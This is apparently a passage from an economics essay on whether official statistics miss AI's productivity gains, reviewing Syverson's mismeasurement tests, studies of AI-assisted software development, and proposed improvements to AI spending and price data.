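American labour productivity growth fell from 2.8 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3 percent in 2005–2015, just as smartphones and social media spread. Many people suspected that the statistics were missing the benefits. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, calculated that without the slowdown GDP would have been about $3 trillion higher, or $9,200 per person. He then looked for signs that output on that scale existed but had gone unrecorded, and found four reasons to doubt it:

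- Productivity slowed in dozens of countries, and the size of the slowdown had nothing to do with how much digital technology a country made or used.
- Even the largest estimate of the internet's consumer surplus was less than a third of the missing output.
- To explain even a modest share of the gap, the industries that make digital technology would have had to grow several times as fast as the statistics showed.
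- Total income had run ahead of total output, as it might if companies were paying people to make things they gave away. But that began before the slowdown, and the extra income was profit, not wages.

The income test is weaker than the others. The wages a company pays to make a free product add to total income, but the company's loss subtracts the same amount, so income needn't exceed output even if free products are valuable. The other three tests are persuasive, and together they suggest that mismeasurement wasn't the main cause of the slowdown.

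They vary in how well they apply to AI. The consumer surplus test is easy to apply and gives a similar answer. Surveys of what free chatbots are worth imply a gain of about 0.2 percent of GDP in eight months, which is too small to mean that the statistics are missing a transformation, though it could grow.

Syverson could treat it as implausible that the technology industries were growing several times as fast as reported, but that test is less reliable now. Korinek and McKelvey's quality-adjusted estimate has AI production growing 27-fold each year. If final buyers bought everything the AI sector made, and statisticians accepted that estimate, AI alone would add roughly 3 percentage points a year to GDP growth, even though the sector is under 1 percent of GDP. The true understatement must be far smaller, because firms buy much of what the sector makes as an input and few users' benefits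 have grown that quickly. Still, the industry's small size alone doesn't rule out a sizeable error.

Researchers could repeat the comparison between countries. If mismeasurement matters, measured productivity in the countries where people use AI most should fall furthest short of what other evidence suggests.

### What happened to the programmers' gains?

Software is a good place to compare the explanations, because programmers adopted AI early and researchers can count what they produce without using prices.

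He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's head of technology set a twelve-month target of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before accepting.

The company came close to the target after ten months. Developers' output rose about 12 percent when they started using AI, and by about half as they gained experience with it. These estimates exclude changes that affected everyone in the same month. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain.

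The bottleneck moved to the people who check the code. Each reviewer had to handle twice as many changes, automated reviewers took over much of the checking, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes the company later reversed didn't rise, although some faults take years to appear. There was almost no gain in old parts of the code, which matters for the wider economy because many firms depend on old software. The company also gave its staff unlimited AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper limit than an average.

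A pull request is a proposed change to code, not a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured output at several stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

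| What the researchers counted | Output after adopting AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

So a 180 percent increase in commits led to a 30 percent increase in released software. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human work that follows it is only 0.25. At that elasticity, the earlier formula for free tasks implies that if writing code were half the cost of making software, unlimited free code would raise output by just 26 percent.

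The gains shrank further when the software reached its users. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and less in Google Play. But total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased in any of the four marketplaces the researchers checked. The extra apps may be low quality, or people may need longer to find them.

Faulty price indexes can't explain this pattern, because the researchers counted releases and downloads directly. AI's effect so far is therefore more likely to be small than to be large but unmeasured, at least for public software. However, one release may now contain more improvements than it used to, which a count of releases would miss. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves. And because developers chose when to adopt AI, other changes in their work could affect the estimates.

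The results from the single company better fit the explanation that AI's productivity gains are delayed. Its developers' gains kept growing with practice, and a firm that learned to check code faster might release much more of it.

### Which statistics would help?

A better record of what firms spend on AI would show whether the economy is in the early part of a J-curve. The Census Bureau's Annual Integrated Economic Survey was due to ask about this spending for 2025. The question covers purchases of AI, but the J-curve depends at least as much on training and reorganisation, which are harder to record. The results will also be slow to arrive, as Goldschlag notes that in mid-2026 the bureau had published no data from the survey for years after 2023.

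Economists also need to know which tasks and parts of a business people use AI for, and how much. Simple adoption rates can change with the wording of the survey question. In November 2025 the Census Bureau switched from asking firms whether they used AI to produce goods and services to asking whether they used it in any business function, and the share answering yes rose from 10 to 17 percent. Some workers also don't realise that their software contains AI, and a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as a firm that has rebuilt its accounts department around AI.

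The government's main monthly survey of workers doesn't ask about AI, so researchers have to combine its job data with exposure scores. Bick and colleagues find that those scores explain only part of the variation in actual use. Their survey now measures use task by task. If economists could link such data to the same firms' output over several years, they could see whether heavy users' gains grow with time, as the delay theory predicts, or stay small.

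Quality-adjusted prices would help test for mismeasurement. AI companies usually charge by the token, a small piece of text, and Soto and colleagues warn that a better model may cost more per token but need fewer tokens for each task. Suppose an old model costs $1 per million tokens and uses a million to check a contract, while a new one costs $5 per million and uses 100,000. The price per token has risen fivefold, but the cost of checking a contract has fallen from $1 to 50 cents. Most firms don't publish what they pay, which makes even this simple comparison difficult.

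Accurate prices for the AI that firms buy as an input would only shift measured output from one industry to another, leaving total GDP unchanged. If a law firm uses AI, for example, total GDP changes only if statisticians also find that its clients are getting more or better legal work for their money.
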